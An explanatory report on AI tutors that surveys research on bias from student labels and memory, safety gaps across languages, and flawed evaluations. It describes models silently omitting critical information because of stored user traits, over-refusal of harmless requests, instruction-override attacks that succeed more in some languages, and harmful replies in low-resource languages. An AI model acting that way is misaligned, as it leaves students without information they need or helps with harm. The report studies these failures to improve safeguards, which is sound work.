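Feedback on an essay has no single right answer, so researchers compare its wording. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 3) comment on passages in each of 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders, as a middle-school English teacher would. Half the essays were about compulsory community service and half about a rock formation on Mars that resembles a face. The researchers then repeated the request with one added sentence about the student, for example that the student "has an English language learner designation".

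To find out which words the added sentence made more or less common, they compared the odds of each word in the two sets of feedback. Suppose that "evidence" appears 300 times in 50,000 words of feedback without the label, and 150 times in 50,000 words with it. The odds of the word have halved, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is −0.70. The standard error, which measures how much the figure would vary by chance, is about √(1/300 + 1/150) = 0.10. Dividing −0.70 by 0.10 gives a *z*-score of −7, far too large for chance. A word that fell from four appearances to two would have the same ratio but a *z*-score of only −0.8, which could easily be chance. (These counts are invented, and the real calculation includes a correction that steadies the estimates for rare words.)

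Tan and colleagues kept words that appeared at least 30 times and had a *z*-score above 1.96 or below −1.96. They dropped words about the essay topics and words that stood out in only one model. Then they read the 20 strongest remaining words for each label in context. The table gives examples.

| Label | Compared with | More common in feedback | Less common in feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| English language learner | No label | spelling, verb, tense, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning, counterargument |
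| Learning disability | No label | great, let's, easier, simpler | reasoning, analysis, argument, vague |
| Black | White | great, powerful, stereotype, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
| Female | Male | love, wonderful, empathy, feel | specific, explain, data, contradict |
| Unmotivated | Motivated | let's, great, interesting, love | clarity, structure, nuanced, correct |

Tan and colleagues conclude that students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled received more praise and less constructive criticism. They compare this with research finding that some teachers overpraise minority students and avoid criticising them for fear of appearing racist. A student might enjoy such feedback and never learn that their essay lacked evidence.

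Feedback for students labeled as English language learners was poor in a different way, because the models corrected grammar and spelling more but commented less on the arguments. The models also corrected the English of students labeled Hispanic, even though the essays were the same under every label.

Labeling a student as a language learner raised the share of 20 words typical of that label from 4.9% to 8.7% of the feedback, excluding very common words and words about the topic. Some increase was certain because the researchers had picked those words for being more common with the label. But labels often had effects about ten times as large as those of the students' real characteristics or the essays themselves. Word counts cannot show whether a comment was right or would have improved the next draft.

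When the researchers gave the models names such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily instead of labels, some of the same language appeared, but less of it and less consistently. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini also reacted less to names than to explicit descriptions. Llama 3.1 8B, however, barely responded to explicit descriptions, while names that signalled both gender and ethnicity produced a gap of 0.21 in physics. Keeping labels out of the tutor's instructions would therefore remove the more reliable trigger in most of these models, but names could still affect their answers.

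Labels can also make a model's judgement more favourable. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) found that models giving college advice rated students described as African American or Asian above otherwise identical students with no stated background. This is the opposite of the human tendency to underestimate African American students. The higher rating could still harm a student who needs to hear that their application is weak.

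### What a tutor remembers

Memory makes these effects harder to notice, because a remark from one conversation can influence answers months later. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five inexpensive models, some released in 2026, on 100 everyday questions about topics such as health, money and safety. Each question had two or three points that the user needed to know. The table shows how often answers left out at least one of them, depending on what the model had in memory.

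| Model | Only relevant facts | Plus "Prefers short, simple answers" | Plus the model's own notes on an anxious user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 14% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 7% |

A stored preference for short answers at least doubled the omissions in every model. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers did not indicate that anything was missing. Most of the increase came from the answers being shorter, since at equal length the preference added only about three percentage points. Short answers can still include what matters. When a user asked where to put a petrol generator out of the rain, Gemini gave the safe distance from the house in a 23-word reply.

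For the last column, the user had mentioned being anxious and hopeless with numbers and forms during an unrelated chat. The models usually recorded this as a lasting trait. Part of the rise in omissions came from having had any earlier conversation, and only DeepSeek clearly omitted more because of the remark itself. When Cahyono put a description of the user as anxious into DeepSeek's memory, the model usually decided in its written reasoning to leave out specific information because of the user.

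None of these questions came from a lesson, but the same could easily happen in one. A student who once asked for a quick answer before a test could spend the rest of the term getting short explanations that leave out an exception or unit the next topic depends on.

Models are also poor at judging when a stored preference matters. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports that mainstream models were 40% to 90% less accurate than people at this. In tests of four models, Fang, Xu and colleagues (*DRIFTLENS*, 2026) found that stored details such as age, occupation and disability can change a model's reasoning even when the answer still looks sensible. A teacher who reads only a few of the tutor's answers would probably not notice the change.

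### When adapting to a student is fair

Good teachers adapt to their students, and equal treatment does not require identical replies, as the first section explained. Tan and colleagues accept that responding to a student's background may be better than ignoring it, if the approach is explicit and someone is accountable for it.

A reply adapted to a student should still let them learn the same thing. A simpler explanation of ovulation might replace "luteinising hormone" with "a signal from the brain", but it still tells the student when in the cycle an egg is released. The student could learn nothing from Claude's refusal. Similarly, *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) says that for factual questions, memory may influence how a model presents an answer but should not change the answer itself.

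A model can adapt its style to a student and become less accurate at the same time. When Akpinar and colleagues described the user as a beginning reader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used simpler language and more examples, which a young student would probably welcome. But its accuracy on a set of very hard science questions fell from 54.7% to 48.5%, even though using simpler language doesn't require making more mistakes.

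Essay feedback is harder to judge because a teacher has to choose what to comment on. A list of 20 comments would overwhelm most students, and a language learner may well want more help with grammar. But the models already had the essay, so they could detect frequent verb tense errors without being told that the student was a language learner. If there were few such errors, the label was no reason to look for more. Knowing the student's first language could reasonably change how a tutor explains an error, for instance by comparing English tenses with those of Hindi, but it shouldn't stop the tutor from pointing out that the argument has no evidence.

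Some feedback also went wrong when the student was labeled as having a learning disability. It urged the student to write shorter, simpler sentences, which asks less of their work. Writing the feedback itself in short, clear sentences could help a student who reads slowly. A school might agree to ask less of a particular child after looking at their writing, but a model that has only a label has no basis for deciding this.

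A tutor sometimes needs to leave an exception to a rule for next week, or withhold an answer so that the student can work it out. The student should get the missing part later, and the decision to withhold it should depend on what the student has just done or asked for. Telling everyone "try the next step yourself" is teaching, but if a tutor tells only students from poor villages that a topic is beyond them, they lose part of the lesson and may never find out.

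### Deciding the content first

If a tutor should change only how it presents an answer to each student, a developer can have the model work out the content before using any information about them. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-stage system that does this without retraining the model.

In the first stage, the system finds descriptions of identity in the request and uses a model to judge whether removing each one would change the information needed for the answer. In a question about the Jewish covenant, removing "Jewish" would change it, but removing "I am a high school student" would not. In the second stage, the system removes the irrelevant descriptions and the model answers the remaining question. An optional third stage adapts the style of that answer to the user and checks whether the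 meaning has changed. If it has, the user gets the neutral answer from the second stage.

The researchers had reason to think this would work, because the model's knowledge seemed to stay the same whoever was asking. They trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. The classifier was right 86% to 87% of the time for each of the 18 identities they tried, while the accuracy of the model's written answers varied by up to 3.8 percentage points across them.

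They measured bias as the average distance between each identity's score and the mean for all identities. For example, if two groups scored 82% and 78%, the mean would be 80% and the bias 2 points. The table shows how much the first two stages changed this measure across three open models, compared with instructing the model not to assume or use the user's identity.

| Test | Instruction to disregard identity | Content first |
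|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 11% lower | 77% lower |
| Difficult general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 73% lower | 89% lower |
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 10% lower | 73% lower |
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongReject) | 32% higher | 57% lower |

Zhang and colleagues put the overall reduction at 77%. The gaps were mostly small already, usually under one percentage point by this measure, and the large improvement on general knowledge came mainly from one model, gpt-oss-20B. The method did not make answers worse. On all four tests, Llama scored within half a percentage point of its results when the request included no identity. The researchers checked 500 of the rewritten questions by hand and agreed with 98.8% of them.

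They tested the third stage only on reading difficulty, with one version of each answer for a high-school student and one for a user with a doctorate. The two versions differed clearly in difficulty, and bias stayed low. With an ordinary instruction to adapt the style, bias increased on two of the three tests.

Cahyono tried a similar remedy on newer models. The user asked for a simple reply, and the memory described them as anxious and fond of short answers. Before seeing this profile, the model listed one to three points the user had to know, which it then had to include in its simple answer. The table compares how often answers still missed a critical point under this method and under a one-line instruction never to leave out important information and to mention any omission.

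| Model | No remedy | One-line instruction | Essential points first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 58% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47% | 31% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 26% | 26% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23% | 13% | 10% |

Listing the points first worked better than the instruction in four of the five models and about as well in Haiku, but it required one extra request to the model. The main effect of the instruction was to add a note that the answer had left something out. That would at least let a student know to ask for more, but the student would still have to know what to ask.

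Neither experiment involved tutoring. Zhang and colleagues' system also removes only stated identities, so it would not help a student whose dialect or weak English affects the reply. For essays, a tutor could choose its main comments on argument, evidence and grammar before it sees the student's profile, and use the profile only to decide how to explain them. A tutor for younger children would need some of the profile earlier, because a student's age and what they have already studied should affect what it teaches next. A developer could leave ethnicity and family income out of the profile, because they should not affect that choice.

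## Refusals and safeguards across languages

A tutor's safeguards, such as its safety training and any filters on its replies, may work less well in some languages than in others. A student might ask in Somali how to get into a classmate's account and receive help that the same model would refuse to give in English. Another might ask in Kiswahili how contraception works, what heroin does to the brain or how the Rwandan genocide began, and get a refusal instead of an explanation.

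Researchers measure harmful replies and over-refusals separately. The harmful-reply rate is the share of harmful requests that get harmful help, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Both rates are needed to judge a model, because one that refused everything would have a harmful-reply rate of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%.

In a school, over-refusal will usually affect more messages than harmful replies will. Suppose students send 200 legitimate questions about sensitive topics and 10 harmful requests in a term. If the tutor refuses 10% of the legitimate questions and answers 10% of the harmful requests, it turns away 20 legitimate questions and gives one harmful reply. That reply could still do more damage than the 20 refusals.

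### A joint test in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that government AI institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Union ran together in the period up to February 2025. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, along with attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Speakers of each language then judged whether the replies were acceptable, meaning relevant and not helpful to someone who wanted to do harm.

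The models are labeled A and B in the results, without identifying which is which. On average, 85.1% of Model A's replies and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Model A's rate was above 80% in every language, and Model B's was above 60%. Rates in the other languages were within about 10% to 15% of the English rate.

The type of harm mattered as much as the language. Safeguards were strongest for intellectual property in most languages and weakest against attempts to trick the model, especially outside English. At least one model gave acceptable replies to only about half of these attempts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Such attempts made up 251 of the 699 prompts in the full English set, but few students write anything like them, so the averages probably overstate the language gap for ordinary requests. On privacy, English scored lower than some other languages, about 8% below the best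 of them with Model A and about 14% below with Model B.

The teams that reviewed each language found quite different patterns.

| Language | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| French | Both models above 90% on ordinary harmful requests, and about 1% from English overall |
| Cantonese | Unacceptable replies about as frequent as in English, on privacy and intellectual property |
| Japanese | 79.8% acceptable for one model and 92.5% for the other, on 400 requests without trickery |
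| Farsi | 21 of 496 replies unacceptable where the English reply was acceptable |
| Kiswahili | The two models up to 31 points apart on the same type of harm |

Some Farsi replies failed because of a detail. When a user asked about a neighbour who was making unlicensed firearms, the English reply advised avoiding contact and telling the authorities, while the Farsi reply suggested talking to the neighbour. Other replies passed the test but were weaker in Farsi. Asked about denying girls an education, a model strongly condemned the idea in English but disagreed only mildly in Farsi, saying that girls could benefit from education. The Farsi answer would be a poor one from a tutor.

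The test also showed some over-refusal. Model A was more cautious about intellectual property in Farsi than in English, and often refused harmless questions about it.

A safe reply is of little use to a student who can't read it. Model B answered 35% of Farsi prompts in English, and one of the models answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English. An early summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), notes that automated scores looked fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers found errors in them, particularly in Telugu and Farsi.

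A tutor that can open student records or send messages to parents is an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks. The institutes later tested two models as agents in nine languages, using about 1,500 tasks that involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, English was only marginally ahead overall, with a pass rate of about 40%. In some cases there was no real difference between languages, and in others English was behind. The best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. The dataset was small, but these results suggest a school should worry about giving such a tutor access to its records in any language, including English.

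### English and Somali

A model can fail to refuse a harmful request without helping with it. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small open models on 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Somali, which has 15 to 20 million native speakers. Every model also had an English instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. A judge model sorted the replies into refusals, harmful help and unclear text, which included nonsense and replies in the wrong language or on another subject. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, labelled the few cases the judge model declined to sort and checked a sample of the rest.

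Dahir also wanted to know how well the models handled ordinary Somali, so he gave them 50 harmless requests. The last column of the table shows how many they refused.

| Model | English: refused | English: harmful help | Somali: refused | Somali: harmful help | Somali: unclear | Harmless Somali requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0% | 7% | 12% | 81% | 0% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 17% | 5% | 4% | 91% | 34% |
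| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 4% | 25% | 4% | 71% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 0% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 4% |

The models refused 40 to 93 percentage points less often in Somali than in English, but they gave harmful help at most 12 points more often. Aya gave less harmful help in Somali than in English because it rarely wrote anything intelligible. When Dahir read the 30 Somali replies that counted as harmful help, only nine were coherent passages mainly in Somali, and all nine came from Gemma.

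Gemma was also the best of the four at answering harmless requests, though it gave a helpful reply to only 32% of them. The other three did so for 2% or less. The models' poor Somali therefore limited both the harm and the help they could provide. As models improve in a language, their harmful replies will become more usable unless developers also improve the safeguards.

Aya refused only 5% of the harmful Somali requests but 34% of the harmless ones, so its refusals in Somali had little to do with whether a request was harmful.

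### Why refusals fail in lower-resource languages

A model might answer a harmful request in Yoruba because it doesn't internally represent the request as harmful, or because it does but this doesn't lead to a refusal. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested both explanations in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, using 23 languages and three of the models in Dahir's study.

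The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages that each make up more than 1% of Common Crawl, 78.9% in languages between 0.1% and 1%, and 43.9% in languages below 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). Gemma's refusal rate fell from 94.5% in the top group to 70.3% in the bottom group, Llama's from 83.5% to 32.5%, and Qwen's from 85.6% to 28.8%.

As in the dialect steering described earlier, Aziz and colleagues found a direction *v* in each model's internal state *h*, this time from the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the ten best-resourced languages. With *v* scaled to length 1, each new request *x* gets a harmfulness score:

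*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*

The score is higher when the model's state lies further in the direction typical of harmful requests. Although *v* came only from well-resourced languages, it also separated harmful from harmless requests in other languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, including some where the model rarely refused. The model's state therefore contained information about harmfulness in those languages, so a lack of that information cannot explain many of the failures to refuse.

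But scores were lower overall in the low-resource languages. In an invented example, harmful requests in English score about 8, harmless ones score about 2, and the model tends to refuse above 5. If harmful requests in Yoruba score about 4 and harmless ones about 0, the two groups are still easy to tell apart, but almost no requests reach 5. Consistent with this, refusals in low-resource languages often recovered when the researchers added more of *v* to the model's state, though these languages needed a larger addition than English or French.

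The repair needed depends on the explanation. If a model had no usable representation of harm in Yoruba, its developer would need to teach it one, probably with many examples written by Yoruba speakers. If the representation exists but its scores are too low, a few examples may be enough to find the right cut-off.

Aziz and colleagues built a repair on this principle. A simple classifier, trained on well-resourced languages and adjusted with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, labels each request as harmful or harmless. The system then strengthens the harmfulness signal for harmful requests and removes it for harmless ones, without retraining the model. Their score is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. Based on their published averages for low-resource languages, the unmodified models scored 34.1 points (43.9 − 9.8) and the repaired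 models scored 54.5. Of two earlier methods given the same examples, one scored 33.6 because models still refused too few harmful requests, and the other scored 6.8 because models refused too many harmless ones.

Strengthening the signal did not make the models refuse every harmful request, and a model may need new training in languages where the two kinds of request are hard to separate. The repair also requires access to a model's internal states, which a school or small company that rents a commercial model does not have. Aziz and colleagues counted refusals but did not measure whether the other responses gave harmful help. Some of those responses in Yoruba or Khmer may have been gibberish, since Dahir found that the same three models often wrote unclear text in Somali.

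### Safety training in more languages

Developers can also train a model to refuse in more languages, and smaller models seem to need this most. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 on harmful requests in 12 European languages. The 8-billion-parameter version gave harmful replies to 0.6% of the English requests, 33.7% of the Slovenian and 34.6% of the Latvian. The rates for the 70-billion-parameter version were 3.3%, 7.4% and 5.6% respectively. A school that runs a small model could therefore get weaker protection against harmful replies, as well as weaker teaching.

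Their warning that English-only safety training is not enough rests mainly on results from the larger model. Starting from models without working safeguards, they compared English-only training with training on an equal number of examples from each of the 12 languages. In the six less-resourced languages, the larger model gave harmful replies to 9.1% of requests after English-only training and 0.8% after training in all 12. The smaller model did slightly better with English-only training (3.3% compared with 6.0%), even though that training used a twelfth as many examples.

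In that training data, every request was harmful and the preferred reply was always a refusal. A model trained this way gets no practice at answering harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, October 2026) therefore used matched pairs of similarly worded requests, one harmful and one harmless. An invented example is "How do I open a locked ___ without a key?", which is harmful if the blank is "neighbour's car" and harmless if it is "suitcase I own". The study produced such requests in up to 60 languages and used 44 of those languages for training.

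They fine-tuned small open models, then gave each one preference training on its own replies. The table covers models that had already received their developers' ordinary training and gives their average results across languages on a separate set of requests.

| Model | Harmful replies: before | After fine-tuning | After both stages | Over-refusal: before | After fine-tuning | After both stages |
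|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |

All four models gave fewer harmful replies after fine-tuning and then preference training. Both versions of Apertus, a Swiss model, also refused fewer harmless requests, while Llama's refusal rate for such requests barely changed. Olmo's rose from one in 37 to one in five. Preference training reduced over-refusal in every model, so a developer who stopped after fine-tuning would often have made the tutor safer but more likely to refuse students' legitimate questions.

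The gains were nearly as large in languages that the training had left out, which is encouraging for languages that no developer has covered. But the training lowered the models' scores on grade-school mathematics problems by 7 to 16 points, with Llama's falling from 84.0% to 68.5%. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the causes were the quality of the general examples they mixed in and overly aggressive fine-tuning. Anyone who adapts a model for tutoring in this way should retest its arithmetic.

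The over-refusal figures may be too high, because some of the refusals they count may have been reasonable. People with safety expertise checked a sample in 11 languages and agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. When they disagreed, it was often because the softened request still sounded dangerous.

### Newer models and proper questions

Neuwinger and colleagues also tested larger open models without training them further. The table compares the original English requests with translated versions, some of which also differ slightly in wording.

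| Model | Harmful replies, English | Harmful replies, translated | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Olmo gave no harmful replies in English but replied harmfully to about one in seven translated requests, while Llama was less safe in English than in other languages. English scores therefore do not predict whether a model will be more or less safe in other languages. GPT-OSS was very safe in every language, partly because it refused nearly a third of the harmless requests. Qwen gave few harmful replies and refused few harmless requests here, but it refused 17.0% of the harmless requests in a second set.

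A test that only translates English requests would miss some of the failures that appear when requests mention local groups, events or institutions. With these local details added, most of the models gave fewer harmful replies, but they often failed on different requests from before.

Newer commercial models hardly ever refuse medical questions, which are probably the closest match in these tests to a student's questions about reproduction or drugs. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four commercial models in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu, and collected 400 replies per language from each. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, refused 1.5% of the Swahili questions and 2.0% of the Zulu ones, but none in English. GPT-5.4 and o4-mini refused none in Swahili or Zulu and fewer than 0.1% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none in any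 language.

These figures count only replies that openly declined and offered nothing of substance. They exclude evasive replies, which made up most of Gemma's refusals in Haq and Saldías's test of stated identities. Answers that were not refusals could still be unsafe. Across ten models, most of them open, a model judge gave 16.6% of Swahili answers and 22.5% of Zulu answers a safety score of 2 or lower out of 5. Poor terminology was much more common and affected half of the Swahili answers and 64.2% of the Zulu ones. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash scored about as well overall in lower-resource languages as in the others, so a student's chance of a good answer depended greatly on the model.

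Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports similarly low over-refusal on sensitive topics in general. The model refused no harmless requests without a system prompt and 0.34% of them with the prompt from Anthropic's Claude app. It avoided giving harmful help in 94.67% of replies to harmful requests without the prompt and in 99.53% with it. Anthropic's graders were deliberately strict, and the tests excluded the extra safeguards the company normally adds.

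Those results combine Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, all of which have far more digital text than Telugu or Swahili. An average can also hide one weak language, as with Vicuna's low score in Bengali. If each language had the same number of harmful requests and six of them had a harmful-reply rate of 4%, the reported average of 5.33% would mean a rate of about 13% in the seventh.

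### Child safety and self-harm

Anthropic tests child safety and self-harm separately, using both single messages and multi-turn conversations with a simulated user. The child-safety tests include requests whose answers could help someone exploit or groom a child. The self-harm tests check whether the model responds safely and supportively to a user who may be at risk.

| Safe or appropriate replies, Claude Fable 5.1 | No system instruction | With the Claude app's instruction |
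|---|---|---|
| Child safety, single messages | 99.90% | 99.98% |
| Child safety, conversations | 84% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, single messages | 99.30% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, conversations | 60% | 94% |

The conversation scores are imprecise (the 60% has a margin of 14 points either way), but the system instruction clearly made a large difference. A company that builds a tutor on this model writes its own instruction, so its students may not get the protection shown in the right-hand column. The Claude app is only for adults, and Anthropic requires businesses that serve children to add further safeguards, which an instruction about hints and praise won't provide.

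The single-message results again combine all the tested languages. With equal numbers of messages in seven languages, an overall failure rate of 0.70% on self-harm could mean 0.70% in every language, or 4.9% in one and none in the others. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra applies age-appropriate limits for users under 18 more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol, handles harmful requests more safely, and refuses fewer harmless ones. These overall improvements could also be smaller in some languages than in others.

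Dahir's comparison included ten requests for content that encouraged or explained self-harm. On average, the four models refused them 73 percentage points less often in Somali than in English. Ten requests are too few for a precise estimate, and all four models are small and now old. The joint test by government institutes covered neither self-harm nor child safety.

A message written in distress is also different from a request for harmful content. If a child tells a tutor in Somali that they want to hurt themselves, a reply that contains nothing dangerous can still fail them. The reply should be one the child can understand, take them seriously, and direct them to someone they can reach, which an American helpline number would not do. To check this, the tutor's developer would have to test whole conversations written by Somali speakers, with the tutor's own instructions in place.

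## How far the measurements can be trusted

The tests used to measure the gaps in the previous sections have faults that can exaggerate or hide those gaps. Bad translations have made some gaps in mathematics look several times larger than they are. A lenient judge can hide a gap completely, and a test that leaves out students' histories cannot detect differences between students who write in the same language.

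### Mistranslated questions

Many comparisons across languages, including the one by Tonga and colleagues with simulated students, use MGSM, a set of 250 English grade-school mathematics problems that professional translators put into ten other languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) noticed that strong models did surprisingly badly on the French version, although French has plenty of training text. They found errors in both the translations and the marking. In one German problem, an orange that should cost 5 less than a watermelon costs "5 times less". The usual marking program, which picks out the final number in each reply, reads the French "2.000" (two thousand) as 2 and marks correct answers wrong if they are written in Bengali numerals.

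The table shows how far some models fell behind their English scores before and after the researchers corrected both problems.

| Model and language | Original gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 17.6 points | 1.2 points |
| GPT-5, Telugu | 5.2 points | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 3 (27B), Bengali | 53.2 points | 8.8 points |
| Gemma 3 (27B), Telugu | 12.8 points | 6.4 points |
| GPT-5 Nano, Telugu | 17.6 points | 7.6 points |
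| GPT-OSS 20B, Swahili | 22.0 points | 18.4 points |

About half of GPT-5's apparent weakness in French came from errors in the marking, and the rest from errors in the questions. Gemma's original gap in Telugu is close to the 13.2 points in the first section's table, so perhaps half of that figure was also measurement error. But most of GPT-OSS's gap in Swahili remained after the corrections, so bad translations can't fully explain the weakness of smaller models.

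The correction for bad translations may have gone slightly too far. When most strong models failed a translated question, Peter and colleagues had Gemini translate it again, repeating or rewording the translation until models could solve it. This repairs bad translations, but it could also simplify a good Telugu question that the models had failed because they handle Telugu poorly. The problems are also now so easy for the best models that a gap between languages would be hard to detect.

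Machine translation probably distorts test results more than human translation does. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied English tests machine-translated into 20 European languages. A model was 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer a question correctly when its translation contained an error, even after they allowed for whether the model could answer the English original. By their best annotator's count, 63% of the translated answers were to questions with such errors, which implies an overall loss of about 4.3 points. All the models lost similar amounts, so their ranking hardly changed. A translated test is therefore a safer guide for a school choosing between models than for one comparing languages.

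A loss of four points is larger than GPT-4o's gap on Gupta and colleagues' misconceptions task. That task used machine translation, so the gap may not reflect a real difference between languages. Translation errors cannot explain the much larger fall in GPT-4o's tutoring score.

Safety tests have similar problems. One request in the joint test by government institutes was meant to involve breach of copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the reviewer of the Cantonese replies applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired. Dahir gives two reasons why the measured gap between English and Somali refusals may be too large. The English requests came from well-known tests that the models may have seen in training, while the Somali versions were new. Three of the four models also ran in compressed form, which may harm Somali replies more than English ones.

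### Questions about somewhere else

Even when an American test is translated perfectly, its questions are still about America. A Telugu-speaking student needs a tutor that knows about the Kakatiya kings, and a translated question about the US Constitution doesn't test that knowledge.

Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, commissioned 500 questions about local topics in each of 31 languages and compared models' scores on them with their scores on questions translated from English. For some languages, a model's two scores differed by up to 22 points. The differences went in both directions and nearly cancelled out across languages, so a translated test can make a model look better or worse at local knowledge than it is. The models dated from 2024, and the best answered only about a third of the local questions correctly.

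A translated test is fairly good evidence of how well a tutor handles fractions, but poor evidence of how well it handles local history. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) ranked 29 models on translated general-knowledge questions and on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, the rankings agreed at up to 0.89 for exams on widely shared school content, but only 0.51 for facts about Sweden. The Swedish test also required written answers instead of multiple choice, which may account for some of the difference. The review *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) likewise found that results from localised tests matched local people's judgements better than results from translated tests did (0.68 compared with 0.47).

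### Model judges

Researchers often use model judges because human graders are slow and expensive. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), the full report on the government institutes' test, shows how often the model judge and the human reviewers disagreed.

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
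| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

The judge did better in Kiswahili than in Japanese, so it was not simply worse in languages with less text. However, the prompts differed between languages. Cantonese and Farsi had no prompts that tried to trick the model, and those prompts caused the most disagreement in every other language except English.

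The judge's most common error was accepting a reply that began with a warning and then gave harmful information, which makes a model look safer than it is. In Farsi, the judge also missed refusals unless they came at the start of the reply, and Farsi replies often explain first and decline later because this is more polite. Missing these refusals exaggerates the gap in refusals between English and Farsi, and undercounts refusals of harmless questions in Farsi. These errors did not affect the institutes' published safety rates, which were based on human labels, but many other studies have only a judge's labels.

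A little algebra shows how a judge can distort a gap. Let *p* be the true share of acceptable replies, *f* the share of bad replies that the judge accepts, and *g* the share of good replies that it rejects. The share it reports as acceptable is:

*p*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

If the judge accepts the same share of bad replies (*f*) and rejects the same share of good ones (*g*) in both languages, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − *f* − *g*), so it is too small. Suppose 90% of a tutor's replies are acceptable in English and 80% in Telugu, and the judge accepts 20% of the bad replies and rejects 5% of the good ones. The measured rates will be 87.5% and 80.0%, which shrinks the gap from 10 points to 7.5. If the judge instead accepts 60% of the bad replies in Telugu but is unchanged in English, the measured Telugu rate will be 88.0% and the gap will disappear. This judge would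 disagree with human graders on 16% of the Telugu replies, about as often as the real one did.

High agreement can also be misleading. In Dahir's Somali study, the judge's labels matched his on all 74 replies that both had labelled. But 41 were refusals, which are typically short and formulaic, 27 were obviously unclear text, and only six gave harmful help. A judge that missed 39% of harmful replies would still have a 5% chance of getting all six right. Dahir could also see the judge's labels while checking, and he points out that the result mainly shows how easy the replies were to tell apart.

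Quality is harder to judge than refusal. In Zhou and colleagues' study of less fluent English, the judge's scores for 100 replies had a correlation of 0.55 with the average human scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in ranking. The judge's scores therefore carry information about quality, but they are too noisy to be much use for assessing a single reply. This noise tends to average out over thousands of replies, but a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, would not.

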